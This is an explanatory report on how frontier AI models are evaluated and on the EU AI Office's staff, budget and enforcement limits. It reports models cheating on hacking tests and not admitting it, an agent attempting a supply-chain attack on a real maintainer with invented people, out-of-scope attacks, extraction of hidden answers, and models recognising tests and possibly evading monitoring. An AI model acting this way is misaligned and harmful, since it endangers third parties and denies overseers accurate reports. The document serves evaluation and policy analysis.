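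OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro only in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, because the older test was increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems had appeared in models' training data. OpenAI has now withdrawn the recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories. In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the FrontierMath mathematics test, published a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A regulator that wrote a particular benchmark into its rules would probably have to amend them within a year or two.

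Even with sound tasks, evaluators have to get the model to do its best, because an attacker will try to. The result depends heavily on the harness, the software that feeds a model information and carries out its actions. On the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a neutral harness and 99.9% with one that relied on proprietary software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The budget for each run matters as much. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy cost about $50, so an evaluator who stopped each run at $20 would probably have recorded repeated failures from a model that succeeded every time.

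Even when the answer to a task is easy to check, such as a password, a model can reach it by a route the evaluators never intended. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that AISI looked for cheating by five leading models on its hacking tasks and found that all five had cheated, and that most did not admit it when questioned. An automatic scorer would have counted at least some of those answers as successes, so someone has to read the transcripts rather than rely on the model's own account of what it did.

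### "It can" and "it can't"

The last step is to infer from the results what the model can do. One genuine success proves that a model can do a task under the conditions of the test, but failures, however many, don't prove that it can't, because a better prompt, another tool or a larger budget might have worked.

GPT-6 Astra shows how quickly a finding that a model cannot do something can become outdated. Irregular, a company that tests models' ability to hack, examined Astra around its release in September 2026. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, concluded that the capabilities Irregular observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". By December, AISI had watched the same model break into a hardened network 11 times out of 11. Irregular's targets may well have been tougher than AISI's, and Irregular was careful to describe only what it had observed. But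 if an official had shortened its conclusion to "Astra cannot break into hardened networks", AISI's result would have proved that false.

Successful runs need inspection too. AISI had misconfigured a router in Zero Energy, which let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The runs therefore establish that Astra can take over this network from a position inside it, but not that it can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

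Claims that a model *will not* do something are even harder to establish. Suppose a model is able to attack strangers' computers, but its provider says that it doesn't. This is a claim about how often the model carries out such attacks, across every situation in which anyone might use it. Testing can never show that the rate is zero, but it can establish an upper limit.

### How many clean runs are enough

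Let p be the share of runs in which a model misbehaves. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them in a row are clean is (1 − p) to the power of n. Statisticians usually set the ceiling at the value of p for which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, n trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

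| Clean runs | Supports a failure rate below | Failures still possible in a million uses | Cost at $168 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 | $5,040 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | $50,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | $504,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | $5.04 million |

The last column uses the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. Most tests cost far less, but the most serious misbehaviour has appeared in long agent tasks. Time is also a constraint. The median run took 15.4 hours, so 30,000 consecutive runs would take more than fifty years.

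If one failure occurs in n runs, the ceiling on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, so an evaluator would need around 475 runs to support "below 1%", instead of the 300 needed with no failures.

A reported rate of zero therefore means little without the number of runs. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. If a model never did so in 50 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 6%, but after 3,000 such runs it could be no higher than about 0.1%.

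The formula also assumes that the scorer catches every failure. If it catches half, the ceiling doubles to 6/n, and nobody can tell from the clean runs that this has happened. The formula applies to runs drawn at random from some set of situations, but a person trying to defeat a safeguard keeps changing his approach until something works. Even 30,000 clean runs on ordinary requests would provide almost no evidence that the safeguard would stop him.

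### The 122 runs of summer 2026

In July 2026, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges (simulated networks for hacking tests), for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but he refused.

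Unsanctioned actions occurred in ten of 122 runs, or 8.2% (95% interval about 4% to 15%). The rate differed greatly between models. AISI attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
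| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | below about 7% |

The other five models had clean records, but they averaged fewer than nine runs each. That is too few to rule out a true rate of nearly 30% for any one of them.

Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. AISI says the 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviours, most of them from one sustained effort. The right correction is unknown, but if two runs carried only as much information as one independent run, the overall interval would widen to roughly 3% to 18%.

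The larger difficulty is that AISI measured the 8.2% under conditions in which the public doesn't use the models. It had left the internet open, switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules, though agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI writes that it can't yet say how likely the behaviour is under other conditions, but the runs do prove that it can happen without anyone asking for it.

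AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October, it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its work (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). It ran Zero Energy without internet access. That is safer for third parties, but real attackers can use the internet, so the test may understate what the models could do with internet access.

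### Why test runs may not resemble use

In OpenAI's test, Astra stayed within its authorised target and appeared much safer than Sol, but in AISI's test it appeared more dangerous. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, carried out an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of AISI's simulated runs, against 6.3% for Sol. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, also contrasts OpenAI's description of the model with the scope violations that independent testers found.

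Both results can be right, because the tests used different tasks and perhaps different versions of Astra. A rate of misbehaviour describes a model in a particular setting, so a regulator who receives one such figure should want a second from a test that someone else designed.

Tests of ability have a similar problem, and critics mostly think the scores overstate what models can do. The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, published by METR, the research organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points to METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work. A computer can score all of them, none involves dealing with other agents, and few penalise mistakes.

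Figures from real work partly support the critics. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents completed an estimated 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. They did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing code for serving models to users (25%). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that extrapolations of METR's chart dramatically overestimate what AI can do in practice.

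This is a serious objection to forecasts of how soon AI will automate research. It is probably a weaker objection for hacking. An attacker can check automatically whether he has got in, much as a benchmark checks an answer, and he can try another target if he hasn't. A model could therefore be very good at hacking even if it fails at most of a researcher's job.

### Where METR's measurements run out

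When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it got three different results depending on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat (METR, 2026). The model cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
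|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work, so the data provide no useful upper limit.

Besides the cheating, a shortage of long tasks made the estimate less reliable. To estimate a horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of increasing length and finds the length at which success falls to 50%. The curve needs a good number of tasks that are hard enough for the model to fail. METR's suite had few tasks of 16 hours or more, and METR had said in May that it considered estimates above that length unreliable. Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated removed all the data for several of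 the long tasks that mattered most. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, had warned in April that the chart might soon be obsolete.

The scale is also uneven lower down. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain. A regulator who set a legal trigger at some number of hours would need to know how quickly difficulty rises around that point.

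METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. This was reasonable, but the conclusion therefore depended partly on the developer's figures. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and adds that the public shouldn't treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

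METR has since extended its tasks, and its November update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task the models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Longer tasks allow the suite to measure more capable models for a while, but open-ended work needs human judges, which makes each result more expensive and easier to dispute.

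### Models that recognise tests

All of these calculations rely on the assumption that a model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. METR observed that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in use, or hide an ability. It might also behave worse, if it concludes that the people and companies it encounters are fictional. AISI couldn't establish to what extent Mythos 5 believed its targets were part of a game.

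If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, running more tests won't establish how it behaves in use. Even 30,000 clean runs would only support the claim that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.01% of test runs.

Evaluators can look for signs of recognition in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI says it monitors these chains in full. This method works only if the written reasoning fairly reflects what the model is doing, and OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor.

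Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR took some comfort from OpenAI having caught and reported this, since worse tendencies would probably have surfaced too. METR writes that it could become *more* worried if future models showed far less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. This warning applies to OpenAI's drop from 48% to 0%. Astra may simply behave better in such situations, but a model that had learned when to behave well could get the same score.

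METR thinks a traditional test before release cannot settle the matter, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems. Later in the year it got something closer to that access at Anthropic, where it spent 11 weeks on the company's internal data and interviewed staff. Anthropic had said in August that its models had not reached a threshold it had set for itself, the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

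In eleven weeks of unusual access, METR produced an estimate close to the threshold, but the range was too wide to show clearly which side Anthropic was on. METR learned far more from this access than it could have from a benchmark. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders can't check it and have to trust METR's judgement.

### Acting on a lower bound

Evaluators established a good deal in 2026, nearly all of it about what models can do. In April AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a small and weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. These results show that both versions could complete the attack, but ten attempts each are too few to show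 that the newer version was better, since two equally able models could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

By December AISI could also estimate reliability. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts on Zero Energy, so its true success rate under those conditions is very likely above 78%, by the same reasoning that gives the 3/n rule. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the network. It describes the results as minimum capabilities.

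A minimum is often enough to act on. The National Cyber Security Centre told British organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to take offline any old systems they cannot patch or monitor. In the same statement, its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The advice is consistent with that caveat because it is worth following even if the models are somewhat weaker than the test suggests, and it is urgent if they are stronger.

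OpenAI went further in August, when it announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level and tightened its controls without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. The evidence this approach requires is easier to get, because one good demonstration can show danger, while no practical amount of testing can show its absence. Similarly, to order a provider to reduce a risk, the AI Office needs an evaluation that raises a serious and substantiated concern. A few genuine successes on a well-built task could raise such a concern.

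Evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do in a simulation, but not on the harm it will cause, because real networks have defenders and public models have safeguards. Evaluations also never rule a danger out entirely, so a regulator that restricted every model whose dangers it couldn't rule out would have to restrict all of them. It would do better to decide before testing which result will trigger which measure. Unlike "is safe", a criterion such as "solves a hardened network without a planted route in at least half of ten runs" is specific enough for an evaluator to check and a provider to dispute.

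## Counting the regulator's staff, money and time

Setting such a criterion and testing models against it requires staff. Published counts of the AI Office's staff range from about 30 to 145, mostly because they cover different groups at different dates.

### Who works on what

The Office has six units, according to the European Commission's web page *European AI Office*. Two matter for frontier models. The AI safety unit (A3) examines the most capable models, and the regulation and compliance unit (A2) does legal work across the whole Act. The other four mostly promote AI, for example in robotics and health care.

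In May 2024 the Commission announced that the Office would employ more than 140 people when it opened that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). *Why work at the EU AI Office?*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes a slower plan, in which the Commission would transfer 60 of its existing staff and hoped to hire the other 80 people by the end of 2025.

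By December 2024 the Office had about 85 people, only around 30 of whom worked on implementing the Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024). Axel Voss is a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act. Transformer reported a total of more than 125 in the autumn of 2025, and the Commission passed 140 by June 2026, reaching its original target about half a year late.

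Meanwhile, the Office's supervision has expanded to cover AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The first group probably includes most of the well-known chatbots.

Counts of the safety unit alone are harder to reconcile. Stan (2026) reported the lowest, 36, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Within days, other outlets reported 37 and 38. In late September the New York Times put the unit at about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

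| Date | Whole Office | Safety unit (A3) | Compliance unit (A2) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | – | – | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | Over 125 | – | – | Transformer |
| June 2026 | Over 140 | Over 40 | – | Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July 2026 | – | 36 | – | Stan |
| 30 July 2026 | 145 | 38 | 34 | Soares |
| Around 1 August 2026 | – | 37 | – | tportal |
| Late September 2026 | – | About 40 | – | Uuk |

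The July figures agree to within one or two people, about what normal staff turnover would produce. Politis gives 71 for the two units together, and tportal's 37 plus the 34 in the compliance unit also comes to 71. The June figure, which Henna Virkkunen gave in a written reply to Parliament, is somewhat higher. Either the unit lost a few people before July, or she included some whom other officials left out.

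So about 40 of the 145 staff could examine a model, and about 70 could work on a case against its provider if the compliance unit set aside all its other work.

### The posts that may come

*EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in November 2025 the Office was planning to hire another 53 people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out AI systems under supervision. By July 2026 the Commission was proposing 38 extra posts for enforcement. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described the Office as already expanding by those 38 people, but a Commission official told Soares that the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

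The European Commission's recruitment notice, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), supports the official's account. The Commission estimates "approximately 40 job opportunities" in 2027 for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. These are probably the same posts as the 38. The Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment, depending on the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034.

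If it fills all 40 posts and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people by the end of 2027. An unknown share of the new hires will be lawyers and paralegals, so the number of staff who can test a model will grow by fewer than 40.

### Where the critics' numbers come from

Voss asked for more than 200 people in the two units by the end of 2025. He based that figure on Virkkunen's promise that the team enforcing the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, would reach 200 by then, and wanted "the same ambition" for AI. He also wrote that the UK institute, with over 150 staff, had five times the EU's capacity, a ratio based on the 30 people then working on the Act. He did not list the units' tasks or estimate how long each would take.

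The comparison is a fair political argument because it shows how many people the Commission was willing to assign to a similar law. But it could overstate or understate how many the AI Office needs. The office has fewer companies to oversee at the frontier, but establishing whether a model can attack a network is much harder than checking whether a platform has published a required report. Having 200 people wouldn't guarantee quick results either. According to Lawfare, the platform team had a larger staff and years of experience in competition law, but none of its early cases ended in a fine within the first year.

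The other well-known figure comes from Pour Demain, a think tank, which recommended having at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Lawfare reports the recommendation but not the calculation behind it. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish business news report, says the work will probably take more than 150 people, also without explaining the estimate.

The figures also differ in scope. Voss counted both units, including lawyers who work on parts of the Act unrelated to frontier models, whereas Pour Demain's 160 covers only general-purpose models. The apparent shortage depends on which count is used, since 160 is about four times today's 38 but a little over twice 71. The Office would need to add about 50 people in three years to grow from 111 at the end of 2027 to 160. It added 60 in the 19 months to July 2026, so it could hire at that pace if it had the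 money.

### Why hiring takes so long

Low pay is the best-known obstacle to hiring. The salaries are good by the standards of almost any other sector, as the Irish MEP Michael McNamara told Transformer, and EU staff pay little tax on them. But the Commission's pay scales are rigid, so a manager can do little to raise an offer when a company bids ten times as much for the same engineer.

Commission staff must also be EU citizens, which excludes most of the people who have worked on frontier models in San Francisco and many of those in London. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that few Europeans have the necessary skills, and that many of those few move to the United States or prefer other European cities to Brussels.

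There is also pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant who specialises in EU staffing, doubted that there was any "hard-coded requirement" and thought an unspoken political wish was more likely. The pressure may be more formal for some posts, since the European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026), a vacancy notice for the compliance unit, refers to a list of under-represented member states.

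The procedure itself is slow. Under the European Commission's notice for the 2027 posts, a candidate goes through these steps:

1. Send in a form by 8 September 2026.
2. Register separately with EPSO, the EU's personnel selection office.
3. Wait until a post falls vacant and the Commission searches its database for the "best matches".
4. Pass a computer-based test and an interview.

Candidates must also know a second EU language. Passing the test does not entitle them to a job, and someone who applied in August 2026 could wait well into 2027 for a post that the budget might not include. Uuk told Transformer that some candidates had taken other work while they waited.

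Successful candidates get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. Even if 40 new people all stayed for the maximum, the Office would eventually have to replace six or seven of them every year. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain told tportal that the Commission has to offer secure contracts as well as competitive pay. In a unit of 38, each departure removes nearly 3% of the staff and often a much larger share of its knowledge. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor before he joined the Commission in early 2025, has already left. At least two people moved from the AI Office to the UK institute that year.

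The senior posts took longest to fill. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced about 19 months later that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor. In January 2026 it appointed Matthieu Delescluse to head the safety unit. He was an experienced EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience who had worked in telecoms policy and technology funding, but he had no direct experience of AI safety. That need not matter much if his staff have that experience, and some certainly do. Simon Möller, who leads the technical work on AI safety, came from Google. Virkkunen told Parliament that most of the unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity.

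The Commission can hire good people. It hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, but it has much more trouble hiring them quickly and keeping them.

### Borrowed experts

The Commission can also use people it doesn't employ. It had appointed the 60 members of the scientific panel by early June 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026), and they had met once by the end of July. The rules that created the panel date from March 2025, so the appointments took over a year.

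Those rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), spread the panel's seats across many countries. Each EU country, plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, gets at least one member and at most three, provided that it has a qualified applicant and the panel still covers the necessary subjects. Reserving one seat for each of these 30 countries can mean that half the seats are allocated by nationality. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries, which leaves at most 12 places for people from elsewhere, including the US and the UK.

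The panel's sixty experts add much less capacity than sixty employees would. Members serve for two years alongside their ordinary jobs. For each task the Commission may appoint one member as rapporteur and two as contributors, and it pays them only for work that the AI Office has requested. A member who decides on her own initiative to spend a month preparing a warning about a dangerous model apparently gets no more than expenses. If she needs documents from the provider, she first needs the support of a third of the panel and then has to persuade the AI Office that the request is necessary.

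If each member gives ten days a year, which may be a high estimate, the panel provides 600 days, or 120 working weeks, about the same as three more employees. National authorities can also request some of this time, though some governments have yet to appoint theirs. The panel is probably most useful for advice that a small unit cannot supply itself, such as a biologist's view on whether a test of a model's ability to help with biological weapons makes sense.

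Contractors can supply more hours. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety. If a contractor's week costs €5,000, which is a guess, the full amount would buy 1,800 weeks of work, roughly as much as the whole safety unit does in a year. But some of the money has to pay for software and computing, and officials have to supervise the contractors. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office. Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos, according to Pisonero Hernández.

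### Two institutes that cannot compel anyone

The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, has many testers but cannot make companies cooperate. In August 2025 it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. Voss had put its staff at just over 150 the previous December, so it grew by about 100 people in eight months. The AI Office added around 40 in roughly the same period.

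The difference arose because the British government let the institute pay more than ordinary civil service rates, hire people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, and bypass much of the usual bureaucracy. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, compares it to a start-up inside government.

Comparing the institute's 250 staff with the 38 people in the AI Office's safety unit overstates the EU's disadvantage, because most of the institute's staff are not technical. If 20 to 38 people in the unit can run tests, the institute has two to five times as many. The institute's testers can also spend more of their time testing, because it doesn't have to prepare legal cases, answer complaints or defend fines in court.

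Transformer compares the institute's initial £100 million (about $135 million) with €46.5 million (about $55 million) for the AI Office. It doesn't give the number of years each sum had to cover, so the comparison is only rough.

The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal government's measurement laboratory. In 2024 Congress gave its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, up to $10 million, around a thirteenth of the British starting budget. That figure is two years old and predates the change of name, so it is poor evidence of what CAISI can spend today.

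The EU, the UK and the United States all belong to an international network of government testers that, according to Lawfare, is developing shared evaluation methods. The AI Office could gain a lot from this, because a small office that borrowed a test like Zero Energy would save most of the five months AISI spent building it.

### How many evaluations forty people could do

These headcounts don't show whether the AI Office can do its job, because that also depends on how long the job takes. The Commission has not published its own inputs for estimating this, so the following calculation uses made-up ones as an illustration. "Evaluation" here means testing one model for one kind of danger.

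evaluations a year = staff × working weeks × share of time on evaluations ÷ person-weeks per evaluation

Forty people working 44 weeks a year supply 1,760 person-weeks. The rest of the answer depends on the last two terms.

| | 100 person-weeks each | 20 person-weeks each |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of time on evaluations | 3 or 4 a year | 17 or 18 a year |
| 50% of time on evaluations | 8 or 9 a year | 44 a year |

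The same forty people could therefore do as few as three evaluations a year or as many as 44. Headcount is one of the less important inputs. Doubling the staff would double every number in the table, but cutting the work per evaluation from 100 person-weeks to 20 would multiply the number of evaluations by five.

The top figure of 44 evaluations is hard to believe. If 25 of the forty staff can run tests, they supply 1,100 person-weeks a year, and 44 evaluations would use 880 of them, or 80%. The testers also have to read the providers' reports, meet the companies and advise on legal cases. Transformer counts well over 100 responsibilities for the Office as a whole. If evaluations took 20% of the whole unit's time, they would fill about a third of the testers' year, which seems more realistic.

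If five providers each release three important models a year, and the Office tests each model for four dangers (loss of control, cyberattacks, mass manipulation, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons), it would need to run 60 evaluations a year. That is more than the capacity in any cell of the table. Covering only three providers would take 36 evaluations, which is within capacity only in the most optimistic cell. Testing those three providers' models for cyberattacks alone would take nine.

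Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its new powers, similarly told Soares that the Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models. She suggested starting with cyber risks, without ignoring dangers that have not yet caused a visible incident. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Dagens PS that the Commission must resist putting all its resources into cybersecurity and loss of control. It would be hard to follow both recommendations with nine evaluations a year.

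### What would narrow the range

The most useful evidence would be the unit's own records of how many weeks its testers spend on testing. An auditor or a parliamentary committee could ask for these without needing access to any company's secrets.

Records of how much labour past evaluations took would come next. Outsiders know how long some evaluations lasted, but rarely how many people worked on them. If four people built Zero Energy over five months, they spent nearly 90 person-weeks before testing any models. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic would be 33 person-weeks for a team of three. Both team sizes are guesses, but they suggest that neither 20 nor 100 person-weeks is absurd.

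Zero Energy also shows why an average can mislead. Building a test takes much more staff time than running it on the next model. Suppose a new test takes 88 person-weeks and each run takes 9. With the 352 person-weeks it would have at 20% of its time, the unit could build three tests and do nine runs in total. If it built none, it could run its old tests 39 times, but on models that may have been trained on the answers or become too capable for the tasks. An office that published only the number of evaluations it did each year would look better if it built no new tests.

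Computing costs are easier to estimate. At the price of a Zero Energy run, 3,000 runs would cost under 1% of the AI Office's €46.5 million, so for most tests the Office will run short of staff before it runs short of money for computing. In tests for very rare failures, the money might run short first, since 30,000 runs would cost about 9% of that sum.

### Seven weeks at the top

Time is the other constraint, and extra staff only partly relieve it. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, the median leading model stays on top for roughly seven weeks. Five people would need 20 weeks to complete a 100-person-week evaluation, and by then a new model would typically have taken the lead two or three times. They could finish a 20-person-week evaluation in four weeks, while the model was still the best available. Putting ten people on the larger evaluation wouldn't necessarily halve the time,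 because some steps have to wait for others and the provider has to arrange access.

If the purpose is to find out what the most capable model can do before many people are using it, a 20-week evaluation will nearly always finish too late. A late result still has some value, because customers keep using a model after a better one appears and the successor will often share its weaknesses.

Hiring is slower still. The Commission advertised the 2027 posts in July 2026, so even someone who starts on the first working day of January will arrive after the top of the index has changed about three times. It changed about a dozen times while the scientific adviser's post was empty. The delay matters more for the size of the team than for individual skills, because an engineer who knows how to design a test is still useful when a new model comes out. The Commission settled on 140 people in the spring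 of 2024, when it mostly had chatbots in mind, and by the time it had that many staff, it was supervising companies whose agents could break into other companies' networks.

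## Whether rules that cannot be checked still change behaviour

If forty people can carry out only a handful of evaluations a year, AI companies will go unexamined most of the time, but they may still obey the law. Economists have modelled when people obey the law, mostly with speeding drivers, polluters and tax evaders in mind.

### When breaking the rule pays

Much of this work goes back to the economist Gary Becker, whose essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treated lawbreaking as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from the alternatives. The number of offences therefore depends on the probability of conviction, the punishment, and a catch-all term that includes people's willingness to break the law.

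For a company that faces inspections, the probability of conviction has two parts: the chance of an inspection (p) and the detection probability (d), which is the chance that an inspection finds a breach that exists. If F is the penalty and c is the cost of complying, a company that weighs only money complies when

p × d × F ≥ c

An imaginary provider with a turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum fine of €600 million under the AI Act, or 3% of turnover. If complying costs €30 million, the chance of being caught has to reach 5% for the expected fine to match that cost. If the regulator inspects half the providers each year, and each inspection has a 5% chance of finding the breach, the chance of being caught is only 2.5%. The expected fine is then €15 million, so the company saves €15 million on average by breaking the rule.

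Doubling the number of inspections, the detection probability or the fine would bring the company to break-even, and so would halving the cost of complying. But some of these can be changed much more than others.

| Change | Expected fine | Cost of complying | Room to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €15 million | €30 million | – |
| Inspect every provider | €30 million | €30 million | None, since p is already 100% |
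| Double the fine to 6% of turnover | €30 million | €30 million | Some, but only through new legislation |
| Halve the cost of complying | €15 million | €15 million | Some, through clearer guidance and shared tests |
| Raise detection from 5% to 50% | €150 million | €30 million | Detection could double again |

Better detection helps most in this example because the detection rate starts so low. It requires better methods and deeper access, but not more inspections.

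The cost of complying is probably the hardest of the four to estimate. The leading model typically stays in the lead for seven weeks. If proper testing delayed a launch by a month, compliance might therefore cost €300 million rather than €30 million, and p × d would have to reach 50%.

### Why bigger fines cannot replace detection

Becker explained that governments are drawn to heavy punishments because they save money on policing. If offenders are indifferent to risk, deterrence depends only on the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity, so a government can cut the police and raise punishments to match. He expected continuous political pressure to do this, and thought it might explain why eighteenth- and nineteenth-century courts punished so harshly when the authorities caught so few offenders. Similarly, a legislature can put a huge fine in an AI law at no cost, but it has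 to pay inspectors.

The arithmetic stops working when d is very small. If the regulator inspects half the providers, our imaginary company needs to face these fines before it complies:

| Detection probability | Fine needed | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | €120 million | 0.6% |
| 10% | €600 million | 3% |
| 5% | €1.2 billion | 6% |
| 1% | €6 billion | 30% |
| 0.1% | €60 billion | 300% |

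The company couldn't pay the last of these, and if d is zero, no fine is large enough. Current tests may be unable to check a claim such as "this model has no hidden objectives", so d could well be close to zero for that kind of claim.

Regulators also rarely impose the maximum. If the Commission's typical fine were a tenth of the cap, p × d would again have to reach 50%. Becker mentions that judges and juries may refuse to convict when a punishment is very harsh. EU judges would presumably closely scrutinise a multi-billion-euro fine based on a disputed test.

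For ordinary crime too, Nagin concludes in *Deterrence* that the certainty of being caught deters more effectively than the severity of the punishment. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises his earlier work, gives as one reason that criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes. That reason doesn't apply to Google or OpenAI, whose lawyers know the maximum fines, so severity may matter more for companies than for burglars.

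The research firm NSI (2024) ranks the speed of punishment behind its likelihood but ahead of its severity in importance for deterrence. The EU's system is weak on speed because a fine can come five years after a breach ends, and by then the company may have replaced the model many times.

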